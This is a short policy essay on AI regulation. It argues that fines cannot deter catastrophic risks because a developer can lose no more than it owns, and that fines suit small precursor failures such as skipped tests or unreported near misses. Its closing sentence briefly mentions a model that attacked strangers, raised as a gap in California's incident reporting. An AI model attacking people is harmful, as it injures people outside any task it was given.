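Fines work badly for the worst harms because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and a shortcut has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $5 trillion. On average, the shortcut costs the public $50 billion but costs the owners only $5 billion, because they can lose at most their $500 billion. If the shortcut earns them $10 billion, they gain by taking it, and raising the maximum fine from 3% of turnover to 300% would make no difference. Insurance would help only up to the amount an insurer was willing to cover, and no payment would help people who had died. The executives who made the decision might also have sold many of their shares before the disaster.

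For such risks, governments need powers to stop a dangerous release before it happens. Fines can still support those powers if they punish earlier and smaller failures, such as a skipped test, a false statement to an auditor or an unreported near miss. Companies can afford fines for these failures, so the threat is credible, and the failures happen often enough for a regulator to learn how to detect them. To use fines this way, California would have to raise its cap and also widen its definition of an incident, because under current law a developer does not have to report a model that attacked strangers if nobody was hurt.
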